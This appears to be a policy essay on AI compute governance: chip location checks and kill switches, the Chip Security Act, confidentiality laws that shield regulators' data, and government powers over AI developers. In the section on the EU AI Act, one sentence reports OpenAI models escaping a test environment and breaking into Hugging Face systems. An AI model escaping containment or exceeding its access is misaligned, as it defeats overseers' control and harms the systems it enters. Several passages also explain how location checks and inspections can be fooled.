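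The delay in the reply shows where the key is, and so where the chip is, unless someone has extracted the key. A smuggler who extracted it could load it onto an ordinary computer in Singapore and send the chip to China. A chip that never answers may have crossed a border, broken down or gone into a data centre with no internet connection, so someone would still have to investigate.

Inspectors can also be fooled. According to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), American prosecutors allege that smugglers used replica servers to deceive inspectors while the real ones went to China. A replica without a valid key could not pass a signed location check.

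### Where reporting turns into stopping

Engineers could add other functions to a chip that can already sign messages. An attestation is a signed statement about the chip's state, such as which firmware (the basic software that runs the chip) it has loaded. Workload attestation would also describe the job the chip is running, for example how many chips are working together and how much computation they have done. A regulator could learn a good deal about a training run this way, but attestation alone would not let the regulator stop it.

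An expiring licence is a signed permit that lets the chip work normally until an end date, after which the chip slows down or stops unless a new permit has arrived. Remote disabling stops the chip when it receives a signed command, and geofencing stops it when a check places it outside an approved area.

A reporting system can stop a chip if the firmware makes the chip's operation depend on an outside message or the result of a check. Whoever controls the messages or the check can then stop the chip remotely. Without such a rule, a failed location check only gives officials information, and they still have to seize the chip, fine the owner or block the next shipment. Both kinds of system may use the same measurement. If a chip in Singapore doesn't answer quickly, for example, the server can either notify the Commerce Department or not renew the chip's permit.

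| Mechanism | What outsiders learn | What can stop the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | The chip's greatest possible distance from a server | Nothing |
| Workload attestation | What kind of job the chip is doing | Nothing |
| Geofencing | Possibly nothing | A check that places it outside the approved area |
| Expiring licence | That the chip needs renewal | Silence from the issuer |
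| Remote disabling | Possibly nothing | A signed command |

An owner can defeat a disabling command by disconnecting the chip from the network, but this doesn't help against an expiring licence, because the chip stops working unless the licence is renewed. If licences last thirty days, the issuer can stop any chip within thirty days, wherever it is, by not renewing its licence. Chips would also stop by accident if the issuer's servers failed for a month. Combining expiring licences with workload attestation would come closest to a takeover, because the issuer could renew licences only for jobs it approved of, which would give it a say in what a developer trains.

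### The Chip Security Act

The *Chip Security Act*, which U.S. Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, pointed towards mechanisms that could stop chips from working. It gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. The department then had to study further mechanisms with the secretary of defense, including "workload verification methods" and ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. It had to require any mechanism it judged appropriate on exported chips.

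The House moved to a lighter version of the bill, which its Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42–0 in March 2026, soon after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over exports of Nvidia chips to China. That version did not require companies to install tracking technology or a remote shut-off, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

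In June the House sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered the measure as an amendment to the annual defence bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026) gives the department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether anyone has illegally diverted an exported chip. A location check through a trusted server would qualify, and so would regular on-site audits or regular declarations by a reliable company that keeps control of the chips. A company might therefore comply without an electronic link to its chips. The department could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, and demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, sells or guards the chips.

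The June text drops the references to workload verification and to modifying illegally acquired chips. It still requires the department to study enhancements within two years and allows the department to mandate them. The study may cover any method the department considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use.

Supporters say that the bill rules out kill switches. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that it "explicitly forbids" them, and FDD Action (2026), another group campaigning for the bill, wrote that the March text ensured that required mechanisms would not affect how chips function. The June wording is weaker. It says that nothing in the section may be construed "to direct the Secretary to" require a mechanism that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", which may still allow the Secretary to require one. The text also preserves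 the department's other powers under export-control law. If the department tried to require a kill switch, a chipmaker could argue in court that Congress had meant to withhold that power. The chipmaker might win, but a plain prohibition would leave much less for the court to decide.

The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's version of the defence bill included the act and that the Trump administration had not endorsed it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to put it in the final bill, according to unnamed people familiar with the talks. Those people said the measure had undergone few changes, but negotiators had not yet released the final text and Congress had not passed the bill. Congress has passed the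 defence bill every year for half a century.

A related rule is already in force. Since 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department has required a licence for some chip shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in countries including China (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). An operator may also need a licence to start serving such a company with chips it already has.

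Location verification cannot enforce this rule, because a chip in Malaysia stays in Malaysia when a Chinese company rents it. Officials would need customer records or workload attestation instead. The rule therefore gives the government a reason to ask for more than a chip's location, even if it never wants to shut a chip down.

### Nvidia's dispute with China

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, over possible "tracking and positioning" in its H20 chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China to comply with American export rules. *Nvidia warns of disaster* quotes the regulator as claiming that American AI experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips could track their location and shut down remotely. In the quoted statement, the regulator named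 no experts and described no mechanism. But American senators had recently proposed location verification and a study of ways to alter chips that fall into the wrong hands, so Chinese officials had a public reason for suspicion.

Nvidia replied in English and Chinese with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied that its chips contained any such mechanism and urged American policymakers not to require one. He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car. He did not object to optional software that customers knowingly install.

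Outsiders cannot fully check the denial, because Nvidia does not publish all the firmware in its chips. The denial also describes the chips as they were in 2025, so it does not rule out changes in a later update.

Nvidia has since released its own location software, Fleet Intelligence, which customers install on their servers. It estimates where chips are from measurements such as network delay. The program is open source and cannot disable a chip (Jacobs, *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*). It only reads data and sends the results to a cloud service that Nvidia runs (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026). On Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, it also uses attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine and correctly configured. It cannot do this on the older Hopper chips, so their reports are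 probably easier for a dishonest owner to fake.

Fleet Intelligence began as a voluntary tool, and Jacobs doubted that it would do much against smuggling because operators could decline to use it. In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly made it a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in Southeast Asia. At that stage Nvidia did not automatically receive every customer's location data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require the software at all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It will use the software to verify chips' identity and location during Bureau of Industry and Security inspections. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000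 chips and that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for refusing it.

These events support part of the critics' case. Nvidia turned a voluntary tool into a requirement for many foreign customers within a year, under political pressure and before Congress had passed the Chip Security Act. But it did not announce any power to stop those customers' chips.

### Would location checks make disabling easier?

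A kill switch would need a way to identify each chip, a connection to it, firmware that the owner cannot replace, and code that stops the chip. Signed location checks provide the identification and the connection. Officials could also use the record that the June text allows to see which chips to stop. AI chips generally accept only firmware signed by their maker, so an ordinary update could add the code that stops them.

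Location checks might make a kill switch only slightly easier to build. Nvidia could already write a disabling update without a location law, and owners could refuse to install it. A mandate would make refusing harder if chips needed the latest firmware to pass their checks, because an owner who refused an update would look like a smuggler. Regulators could avoid this by accepting older firmware as long as it had no serious security flaw.

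Open designs would let independent experts look for hidden commands. Nvidia's open-source program allows only part of this check, because a kill switch would probably be in the unpublished firmware beneath it.

One-way reporting would let the chip send information without taking instructions. A signed location check cannot be entirely one-way, because the chip has to receive the random number it signs. Engineers could come close by making the part of the chip that answers the check accept only a fixed-length number and by not connecting it to the circuits that control speed or power. The location server then could not be used to send shutdown commands, although they could still arrive through firmware updates.

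Opponents of the original bill also worry about ordinary hackers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that mandatory location checks could weaken the systems that depend on the chips. The June text partly addresses this by requiring the department to weigh new vulnerabilities when it studies enhancements. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the bill does not mandate a specific technology, and that on-site audits would suit data centres with no internet connection. Audits also give a future government no way to disable chips. But replica servers could fool them, so regulators would have to accept more risk of smuggling to reduce the risk of a kill switch.

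### Who would hold the keys?

The June text does not say who would run the trusted servers or hold the keys. In Nvidia's present system, the company receives the data and the Commerce Department checks it during inspections. The damage from a theft would depend on which key the attacker obtained:

- With one chip's private key, the attacker could fake that chip's location.
- The maker's master key, which vouches for the chips' own keys, would let the attacker invent chips and present them as genuine.
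- A licence key would let smugglers forge permits and keep their chips running. An attacker who wanted to stop other people's chips would have to block the renewals instead.
- A firmware-signing key would let the attacker write a kill switch and install it on any chip within reach. Chipmakers hold this key whether or not location checks exist.
- A disabling key would let the attacker stop every chip that could receive the command.

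A system that only checks location needs no licence key or disabling key. If an attacker stole everything such a system added, officials would receive false reports and might lose track of smuggled chips, but no data centre would shut down.

NVIDIA's post cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the American government introduced in 1993 while keeping a way to obtain its keys. Researchers found serious flaws in the system, but the best-known one, which Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while evading the government's access. The case is therefore a poor guide to the risk of stolen keys. The Greek wiretapping case is more relevant because the intruders used a function meant for the police.

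Splitting a key among several holders would make theft harder. Suppose five organisations each hold a share, and any three must cooperate to send a disabling command. If a thief has a 1 percent chance of obtaining each share, independently of the others, the chance of obtaining at least three is about one in 100,000, compared with one in 100 for a single key.

A government is a different threat, because it could order every holder within its territory to sign. Some shares would have to be held abroad to prevent that, but American officials might refuse to give foreign organisations a say over an export control.

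Splitting the key could make chips with expiring licences easier to stop. If three of five key holders must sign each renewal, three refusals would stop every chip. If four must sign, two refusals would be enough. Requiring more signatures therefore helps prevent misuse of a disabling command but makes it easier to stop chips by withholding renewals.

### What a kill switch would add to a takeover

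The Bureau of Industry and Security already does security work, so security agencies would not have to take this system over from a purely civilian regulator. The June text also requires the Commerce Department to consult the secretary of defense when it writes the rules.

The June text does not direct the department to apply its rules to chips inside the United States, at sites such as New Carlisle and Colossus 2. But chipmakers often sell the same product at home and abroad, as Ericsson did when it shipped its wiretapping program to Vodafone Greece. A disabling function designed for exports could therefore already be present in American data centres if a later government wanted to use it. That government would still need legal authority, but it would have to do little new engineering.

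An American agency would gain less from a kill switch at home than abroad. It knows where the largest American data centres are, and with legal authority it could order their owners to shut them down. Its orders are harder to enforce in other countries, where a remote command would work on chips that American officials could not reach. Foreign governments and companies that depend on American chips therefore have more to fear from a kill switch than American developers do, unless those developers also train models overseas.

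Expiring licences could still matter at home if a developer resisted. An agency that orders a company to stop a training run has to issue a decision that the company can challenge. If a licence isn't renewed, the developer loses the use of its chips first and then has to persuade a court to order a renewal.

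## Can confidentiality laws keep regulators' data from security agencies?

Engineers can leave a shutdown command out of a chip, but a regulator needs information to do its job, so a legislature has to rely on confidentiality laws to keep that information from security agencies. The takeover objection depends on these laws failing in a crisis. We can check whether they would by looking at the record of American agencies, which have held confidential data on people and companies for more than a century.

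### How a firewall is built

A complete firewall has five parts:

- A purpose limit restricts what the agency may do with the data. The 1909 law on the census let officials use manufacturers' answers only for statistics.
- A ban on sharing restricts who may see the data. Under the 1909 law, only the census's own sworn employees could examine a company's return.
- Criminal penalties make officials personally answerable. Census staff who disclose protected answers face fines of up to $5,000, five years in prison or both, according to EPIC's *Census Privacy*.
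- An exclusion from evidence stops the government from using the data in court against whoever supplied them.
- An exemption from public-records requests keeps the data from journalists and competitors.

A public-records exemption doesn't stop other government agencies from obtaining a company's reports, so a company can think a law protects its reports when the NSA can still get them. Most laws that restrict sharing between agencies also have exceptions, and officials who want the data usually argue about how broadly an exception applies. Unless someone outside the agency can take that dispute to court, the agency's own lawyers will decide it.

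### Census answers

The American census has one of the oldest confidentiality protections. Anderson and Seltzer (2009), in *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*, reconstruct its history from government archives. In the early 1900s, a federal bureau investigating large corporations wanted manufacturers' census returns, and the secretary who oversaw both that bureau and the census ordered the census director to give it access. The director refused because his staff had promised secrecy, and the cabinet backed him. Congress then wrote the promise into the 1909 census law.

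That law covered businesses, while households had only a proclamation from President Taft assuring them that the census had nothing to do with taxes, the army or law enforcement. During the First World War, officials argued that the proclamation lacked the force of law, and they used people's answers to prosecute men who had not registered for the draft. In 1922 the census director admitted that his staff regularly gave the tax authorities children's ages to help them tax firms that employed child labour. Congress extended the statutory protection to individuals in 1929.

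In autumn 1939 the FBI proposed giving intelligence agencies access to individual census answers. The Census Bureau objected, and President Roosevelt agreed not to send the bill to Congress. After his re-election, his administration forced the census director, William Lane Austin, to retire. Austin's successor, J.C. Capt, revived the idea within days of his confirmation. The Senate passed a bill in August 1941, but a suspicious House committee held it up. After Pearl Harbor, Capt suggested adding the provision to the Second War Powers Act, which Congress passed in late March 1942.

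Section 1402 of that act let the secretary of commerce give any record in his department to any agency whose head requested it in writing for use in the war. It covered records the department already held, including the answers people had given in 1940 under the old promise.

President Roosevelt's rules required agencies to send the budget office a copy of any request for statistical data. In August 1942 the budget office's head of statistics, Stuart Rice, had to remind three agencies of this, and he listed 31 requests they had made in about three months. Most of the releases of business data that Anderson and Seltzer documented concerned war production and procurement. In one case, the Treasury wanted shops' addresses so it could send them war-bond posters, and the Census Bureau began preparing the lists before the Treasury secretary had signed the request. Once releases became routine,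 agencies often seem to have gone straight to census officials, bypassing the Commerce Department's paperwork.

Japanese Americans suffered far more from the suspension of confidentiality than companies did. In 1942 the Census Bureau gave the War Department figures on where they lived, block by block in some states, as the government prepared to move them from the West Coast to inland camps. The bureau apologised in 2000 for sharing them, according to History News Network's *In 1943, Census released Japanese Americans' individual data*. People disputed whether the bureau had also released names until Anderson and Seltzer presented new documents in 2007.

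The Census Bureau had no record of such a release. Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* reports that the two researchers searched the files of the Commerce Department's chief clerk, whose office handled requests from other departments. They found copies of a request from the secretary of the treasury, whose department included the Secret Service. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that in August 1943 the Secret Service had asked for a list of all Japanese Americans in Washington while investigating threats against Roosevelt. The New York Sun's *Census Bureau Aided Internment Of Japanese, Researchers Say* reports that the bureau supplied 76 names, with each person's address, age, sex, citizenship and occupation.

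The 1942 act made the release lawful, and the researchers did not accuse the bureau of a crime. The neighbourhood figures show a different weakness in such laws. A rule that protects individual answers doesn't stop an agency from passing on totals. In 2004, long after Section 1402 had lapsed, it emerged that the bureau had given the Department of Homeland Security figures on Arab Americans by zip code.

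Congress let Section 1402 lapse in March 1947, and the 1929 rule came back into force. When the Federal Munitions Board asked for manufacturers' returns later that year, officials agreed that the Census Bureau would release them only with each company's consent.

### A promise and a statute

In the 1950s, antitrust investigators sought company records from two agencies whose records had very different protection. Oil companies voluntarily reported figures to the Bureau of Mines, which promised on its forms to disclose them only to defence agencies. In 1957 Attorney General Herbert Brownell asked for the bureau's petroleum files during an investigation of oil prices after the Suez crisis.

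The Federal Reports Act of 1942 let an agency pass confidential data to another agency that could collect the same data under threat of criminal penalties. Statistical officials took this to cover only sharing between statistical agencies, but the Justice Department argued that its access to subpoenas met the test. The Interior Department, which ran the Bureau of Mines, at first refused Attorney General Brownell's request for the bureau's data. It gave way in September 1957, over the protests of the bureau's director. Budget officials who had opposed the release then hoped that few people would hear of it, because they feared companies would stop answering surveys.

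The Census Bureau turned investigators away because a specific statute protected its records. Ed Goldfield, then an assistant director, recalled advising Federal Trade Commission officials to check with their own lawyers, who agreed with him.

The Census Bureau had encouraged companies to keep copies of their forms, so the commission subpoenaed those copies instead. The Supreme Court allowed this in 1961 in a case involving the St. Regis Paper Company. Congress reversed the result in 1962, and census law now shields a company's own copies from subpoenas and keeps them out of evidence unless the company agrees.

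### Tax records

Section 6103 of the tax code makes tax information confidential. Congress set strict conditions for disclosing it after Watergate exposed abuses of taxpayers' records under President Nixon. One exception lets other agencies obtain certain information for criminal cases unrelated to tax. The agency must make a written request with the taxpayer's name and address, and the information may go only to officials "personally and directly engaged" in the case.

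In April 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed to use this exception to share data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The agreement led several IRS officials to quit, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Violated Privacy Law in ICE Data Sharing, Judge Confirms* (2026). ICE then asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the IRS supplied 47,289, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026).

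For 42,695 of those people, the IRS matched a name and tax number without checking the address ICE had supplied. The address field only had to contain a five- or nine-digit number that looked like a zip code. In a later ruling, a judge said "Don't Care 12345" would have been enough, according to Thomson Reuters' *Members of Congress Tell Court IRS Unlawfully Gave ICE Bulk Addresses*. A government lawyer told the court that a single ICE employee had received all the responses.

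In February 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to block the agreement itself, because the exception allows the IRS to disclose an address in response to a proper request. On 8 September 2026 it upheld an order blocking the procedure the IRS had actually used, which probably broke the law because it did not require ICE to supply an address and did not limit the data to officials working on each case. Judge Cornelia Pillard called the government's complaint that the order hindered law enforcement "a gripe with Congress, not the court", according to The Straits Times' *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (2026).

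A court in Massachusetts has separately barred ICE and its parent department from using the addresses they received. At an October 2026 hearing on the government's appeal, the judges suggested that the government's reading of the exception could expose nearly anyone's tax returns (Manganis, 2026, *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*). The orders in both cases are preliminary.

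The parties also disagree about the scale of the breach. Fortune's *The IRS turned over confidential taxpayer info to ICE approximately 42,695 times* (2026) takes its figure from the trial judge, who counted every address the IRS released without the required check. The IRS estimated that fewer than 5 percent of its disclosures, or about 2,400, involved an incomplete or inadequate address from ICE.

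The tax confidentiality law worked better than the Bureau of Mines' promise because private groups could sue and a judge could check the IRS's procedure against specific conditions in the statute. The ruling still came too late for the people whose addresses ICE already had, because the IRS began processing ICE's requests in July 2025 and the trial court didn't stop it until 21 November. The appeals court has since warned officials of "steep civil and criminal consequences" for wilful disclosures, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026).

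### Reports meant for security agencies

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies report cyber threats to the government, including details such as the internet addresses that attackers use. The Department of Homeland Security receives the reports and passes them on to other agencies, including the Departments of Defense and Justice and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

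In return for sharing, companies get protection from public-records requests and some lawsuits, and they keep legal privilege over what they share, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* (2026). The act also limits how regulators may use the reports. It therefore shields the reports from the public, litigants and regulators while giving security agencies access. Congress intended that access from the start, so it is not commandeering.

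The act's protections were due to end on 30 September 2025 and lapsed the next day, when the federal government shut down. Congress has since renewed them for short periods, most recently until 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that the House version of the annual defence bill would extend the protections through 2035, and that 35 business associations urged Congress to keep that provision.

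The associations' letter suggests that many companies will let security agencies see their data if the law protects them from lawsuits. AI developers might accept the same terms for incident reports. The 2025 lapse also casts doubt on expiry dates as a safeguard. Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Threat Information-Sharing Law Lapses as Shutdown Begins* (2025) reported that the department would keep its sharing platform running, and Computer Weekly (2026) judged that the lapse had little effect on sharing. But the lapse was brief, and companies had reason to expect a renewal.

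### What the AI laws promise

The EU's AI Act has the most developed confidentiality protections of the AI laws. Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to protect the confidential information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. They may request only the data they strictly need, and they must delete it once they no longer need it.

Under Article 78, companies must still provide information when national criminal law requires it. Article 78(5) also lets European authorities exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries that have agreed to protect it. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) points out that this could help American regulators learn about incidents at American companies. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face,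 which hosts AI models. OpenAI reported this to the European AI Office, but American state laws often don't cover such incidents.

If the AI Office shared a report like that with the Commerce Department, the Director of National Intelligence could ask Commerce for it under Executive Order 12333. Whether Commerce could refuse would depend on American law and the terms of its agreement with the EU.

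Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act leaves national security to the member states, whichever bodies they put in charge of it. If an intelligence service demanded a national authority's copy of an incident report in its own country, the authority would probably need grounds in national law to refuse.

California law lets the state send incident reports to the federal government, which includes the NSA as well as the Commerce Department, so it does little to keep the reports from security agencies. The public gets only an annual report that combines all the incidents, but there are so few large developers that readers might still guess which company was involved.

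The Institute for Law & AI notes that California does not authorise officials to share developers' summaries of risk from internal use, the reports most likely to contain information that a security agency doesn't already have. New York allows officials to share them with "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to include intelligence agencies. Illinois's clause is closer to California's.

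State confidentiality clauses bind state officials and generally cannot block a valid federal subpoena. If a state let developers report to a federal agency instead, federal confidentiality rules would apply to those reports.

The institute treats California's limits on sharing as a defect. It wants developers to report near misses that bear on national security and to preserve evidence of an incident for five years, and it wants the state to have the power to compel records and testimony. These measures would help investigators, but they would also create more material for a firewall to protect. A federal agency could subpoena a developer's copy of the evidence without going through California, which is the same problem Congress had to fix after the St. Regis case.

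Federal protection is even weaker. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), offers confidentiality and nondisclosure terms to developers who voluntarily give the government early access to their models. But the order gives developers no right they could enforce against the government. The NSA's director also decides which models the order covers, so its confidentiality terms can't be meant to keep those models from the NSA.

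A developer could ask for a separate contract with enforceable terms. It could also point to Section 1905 of the federal criminal code, which punishes federal employees who disclose companies' confidential information without legal authority, but only the government can prosecute violations. In 1958 a budget official thought the section should have protected the oil companies, but the Justice Department saw their files anyway.

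The Defense Production Act, the basis of President Biden's lapsed reporting scheme, protects information that a company submits in confidence unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. A president could therefore have released companies' reports without asking Congress to suspend the protection.

### How firewalls fail

The table ranks four kinds of failure by how likely they seem in ordinary times, based on the census and tax records and the Bureau of Mines dispute.

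| Rank | Failure | What officials need | Examples | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reinterpretation | A new reading of an existing rule | Oil companies' files, 1957; tax addresses, 2025 | The oil files stayed open to investigators; courts blocked the tax procedure |
| 2 | Informal sharing | Cooperative staff | Children's ages in the 1920s; direct requests to census staff in wartime | Historians found traces decades later |
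| 3 | Emergency override | An emergency law, or a clause already in the statute | Second War Powers Act, 1942 | Congress let it lapse after five years |
| 4 | Repeal | A majority in Congress in ordinary times | Proposals to open census answers, 1939 and 1941 | Neither became law before the war |

Reinterpretation ranks as the most likely way around a confidentiality law because officials can do it without a vote and present it as ordinary compliance. Informal sharing may be even more common, but it leaves so few records that its ranking is the least certain. Repeal ranks last because opponents can see it coming, and Congress has never permanently repealed the confidentiality protections for census or tax data.

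In a crisis, emergency override would become the greatest threat to confidentiality, because it can open every record at once. Capt had drafted his text before Pearl Harbor, and the war ended opposition in the House. This supports the takeover objection that legal limits fail when officials are most alarmed. But the wartime suspension had an end date, after which the old rule applied again.

The census rule that only the bureau's own staff may see individual returns has lasted longest. It has protected businesses since 1909 and individuals since 1929, except between 1942 and 1947. Congress wrote it for one agency, which needs the public's trust to do its work, and backed it with criminal penalties. Section 6103 has lasted nearly fifty years, and its precise conditions gave judges definite rules to enforce in 2025. Promises without a statute behind them did much worse. Officials set aside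 Taft's proclamation within about eight years, and the pledge on the Bureau of Mines' forms gave way once the attorney general pressed hard enough.

None of the five parts of a firewall would have protected the 1940 census answers from a later law that covered existing records. Deleting the answers would have protected them, and nineteenth-century Australian statisticians were prepared to destroy individual returns to keep them confidential. The AI Act's duty to delete data is the closest equivalent in the AI laws, but it depends on the regulator deciding that it no longer needs a file. An AI regulator could delete the technical details of an incident after closing its inquiry and keep only its findings, but it could not then recheck those findings if a similar incident occurred.

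## What can a government seize with no oversight system in place?

The takeover objection assumes that a government without registers, reports or access to laboratories would find AI developers hard to control. If officials can already control developers by sending a letter, regulators' systems would help a security agency very little, even if confidentiality laws were weak. American presidents have taken over private businesses many times, and in 2026 officials twice used general powers against Anthropic. These cases provide a way to test the assumption.

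### Railroads, factories and steel mills

President Wilson took control of the American railroads on 28 December 1917, two days after he announced it. The country had been at war for nearly nine months, freight cars had piled up around the eastern ports, and the competing companies had failed to run their lines as one network. Wilson relied on a clause in a 1916 army funding act that let the president take over transport systems in wartime. His treasury secretary, William McAdoo, became director general of the railroads. Congress settled the owners' compensation in March 1918, and the government returned their lines in March 1920, more than fifteen months after the armistice.

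Critics of civilian oversight could cite Wilson's takeover of the railroads, because the railroads already had a regulator. The Interstate Commerce Commission had supervised them since 1887 and collected their accounts in a standard form. But those records mostly helped Congress work out what to pay each company. Wilson's authority came from the army act, and McAdoo drew most of his managers from the railroad companies.

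During the Second World War, the US government seized several dozen factories, mines and other businesses, usually to end a strike or enforce a ruling on wages. In June 1941, six months before the United States entered the war, about 2,500 soldiers took over an aircraft factory in Inglewood, California, where workers were on strike. The strike collapsed within days, and the army left in early July. In April 1944, soldiers carried Sewell Avery, the chairman of the mail-order company Montgomery Ward, out of his Chicago office. Lower courts disagreed about whether wartime law allowed the government to seize a retailer. The Supreme Court never settled the question because the government returned the business before the Court could rule.

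The soldiers could find an aircraft factory or a department store without a register, but they needed people who could run it, and they usually kept the ones already there. An officer would take formal possession, post a notice and tell the managers to carry on.

President Truman did much the same with steel in 1952, during the Korean War. On the evening of 8 April, hours before steelworkers were due to strike over pay, he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running them for the government. The companies sued at once, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled for them six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. Truman returned the mills, and the workers went on strike.

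Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president needed authority from either a statute or the Constitution, and that he had neither. Lawyers now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which sorts a president's actions into three categories:

- If Congress has authorised the action, the president's power is at its greatest, and a challenger will probably lose.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends on circumstances.
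- If the action conflicts with what Congress has decided, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and courts should look at it most sceptically.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category. Congress had considered giving presidents a seizure power in a 1947 labour law, but had chosen other ways to deal with strikes. At the time, the Defense Production Act contained a procedure for taking property, but the government's lawyers called it too slow.

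Jackson had defended the Inglewood seizure in 1941, as Roosevelt's attorney general. In the steel case, he pointed out that the aircraft company had been under contract to supply the government, while nobody claimed that about the steel companies. An AI developer that sells to the Pentagon may therefore be more exposed to seizure than one that does not.

No current statute plainly lets a president take over an AI laboratory, and Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to take property lapse in 1953. A president who seized a laboratory without clear statutory authority would be acting in one of the two weaker categories of presidential power that Justice Jackson described in *Youngstown*. Relying on an existing statute that seems to fit is much safer legally, and officials did that twice in 2026.

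### Powers that officials could use on AI developers today

The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* surveys the statutes an administration might use without new legislation. It concludes that they could not add up to a full licensing system for AI. It ranks the Defense Production Act, export controls and emergency economic powers among the most promising. The table also includes the supply-chain laws that the Pentagon used in 2026.

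| Power | What officials can order | What they cannot clearly order |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, contracts and supplies | A company to fill government contracts before others; on paper, who receives scarce goods such as chips | A company to invent or train something it does not already supply |
| Defense Production Act, information | Answers and records, by regulation or subpoena | Any change to a model or its release |
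| Export controls | No access for foreigners without a licence, even inside the United States | Sales to the government, training of a model, or removal of openly published software |
| Emergency economic powers | A freeze on property, or a ban on transactions, in which foreigners have an interest | Purely domestic business, or any work for the government |
| Supply-chain designations | Removal of a company's products from government systems and, within limits, contractors' government work | An end to public sales, or changes to the product |

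Most of these powers let officials forbid something. The main exception is the Defense Production Act, which lets them compel a company to do work. During the Covid-19 pandemic, officials used it to require companies to produce masks and ventilators on a government timetable. They have not used the Act's power to allocate goods since the end of the Cold War. The institute imagines a government giving chips only to developers that meet its conditions, or ordering other developers to work on something else, but considers such steps unlikely and more aggressive than any precedent.

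It is unclear whether the Act could force a developer to provide a model on the government's terms, and no court has decided the question. The regulations let a company turn down an order for something it does not supply, or from a customer who rejects its normal terms of sale. A developer could argue that a model without its usual limits is a different product. Officials could reply that they want the same product and that a contract clause should not stand in the way of national defence.

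The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 gives the president emergency economic powers once he declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The proposal to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers relied on this Act. Nearly every large AI developer has foreign customers and investors, so a president could use the Act to interfere with much of its business, but not to tell its engineers what to build.

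Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closer to seizure, since it lets the president take control of communications facilities in a war or similar emergency. Congress wrote it for radio stations and telephone lines, and the institute considers it one of the less promising options for AI.

### The Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, told EconTalk (2026) that the Biden administration had accepted limits on their use. The Trump administration kept those limits when it expanded the contract in 2025 to as much as $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

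According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that it had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

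Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X. He also barred companies that did business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The agency that buys technology for the rest of the government immediately suspended Claude, and the federal personnel office blocked it. Over the next few days, the Treasury stopped using it, and the agency that manages nuclear weapons sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

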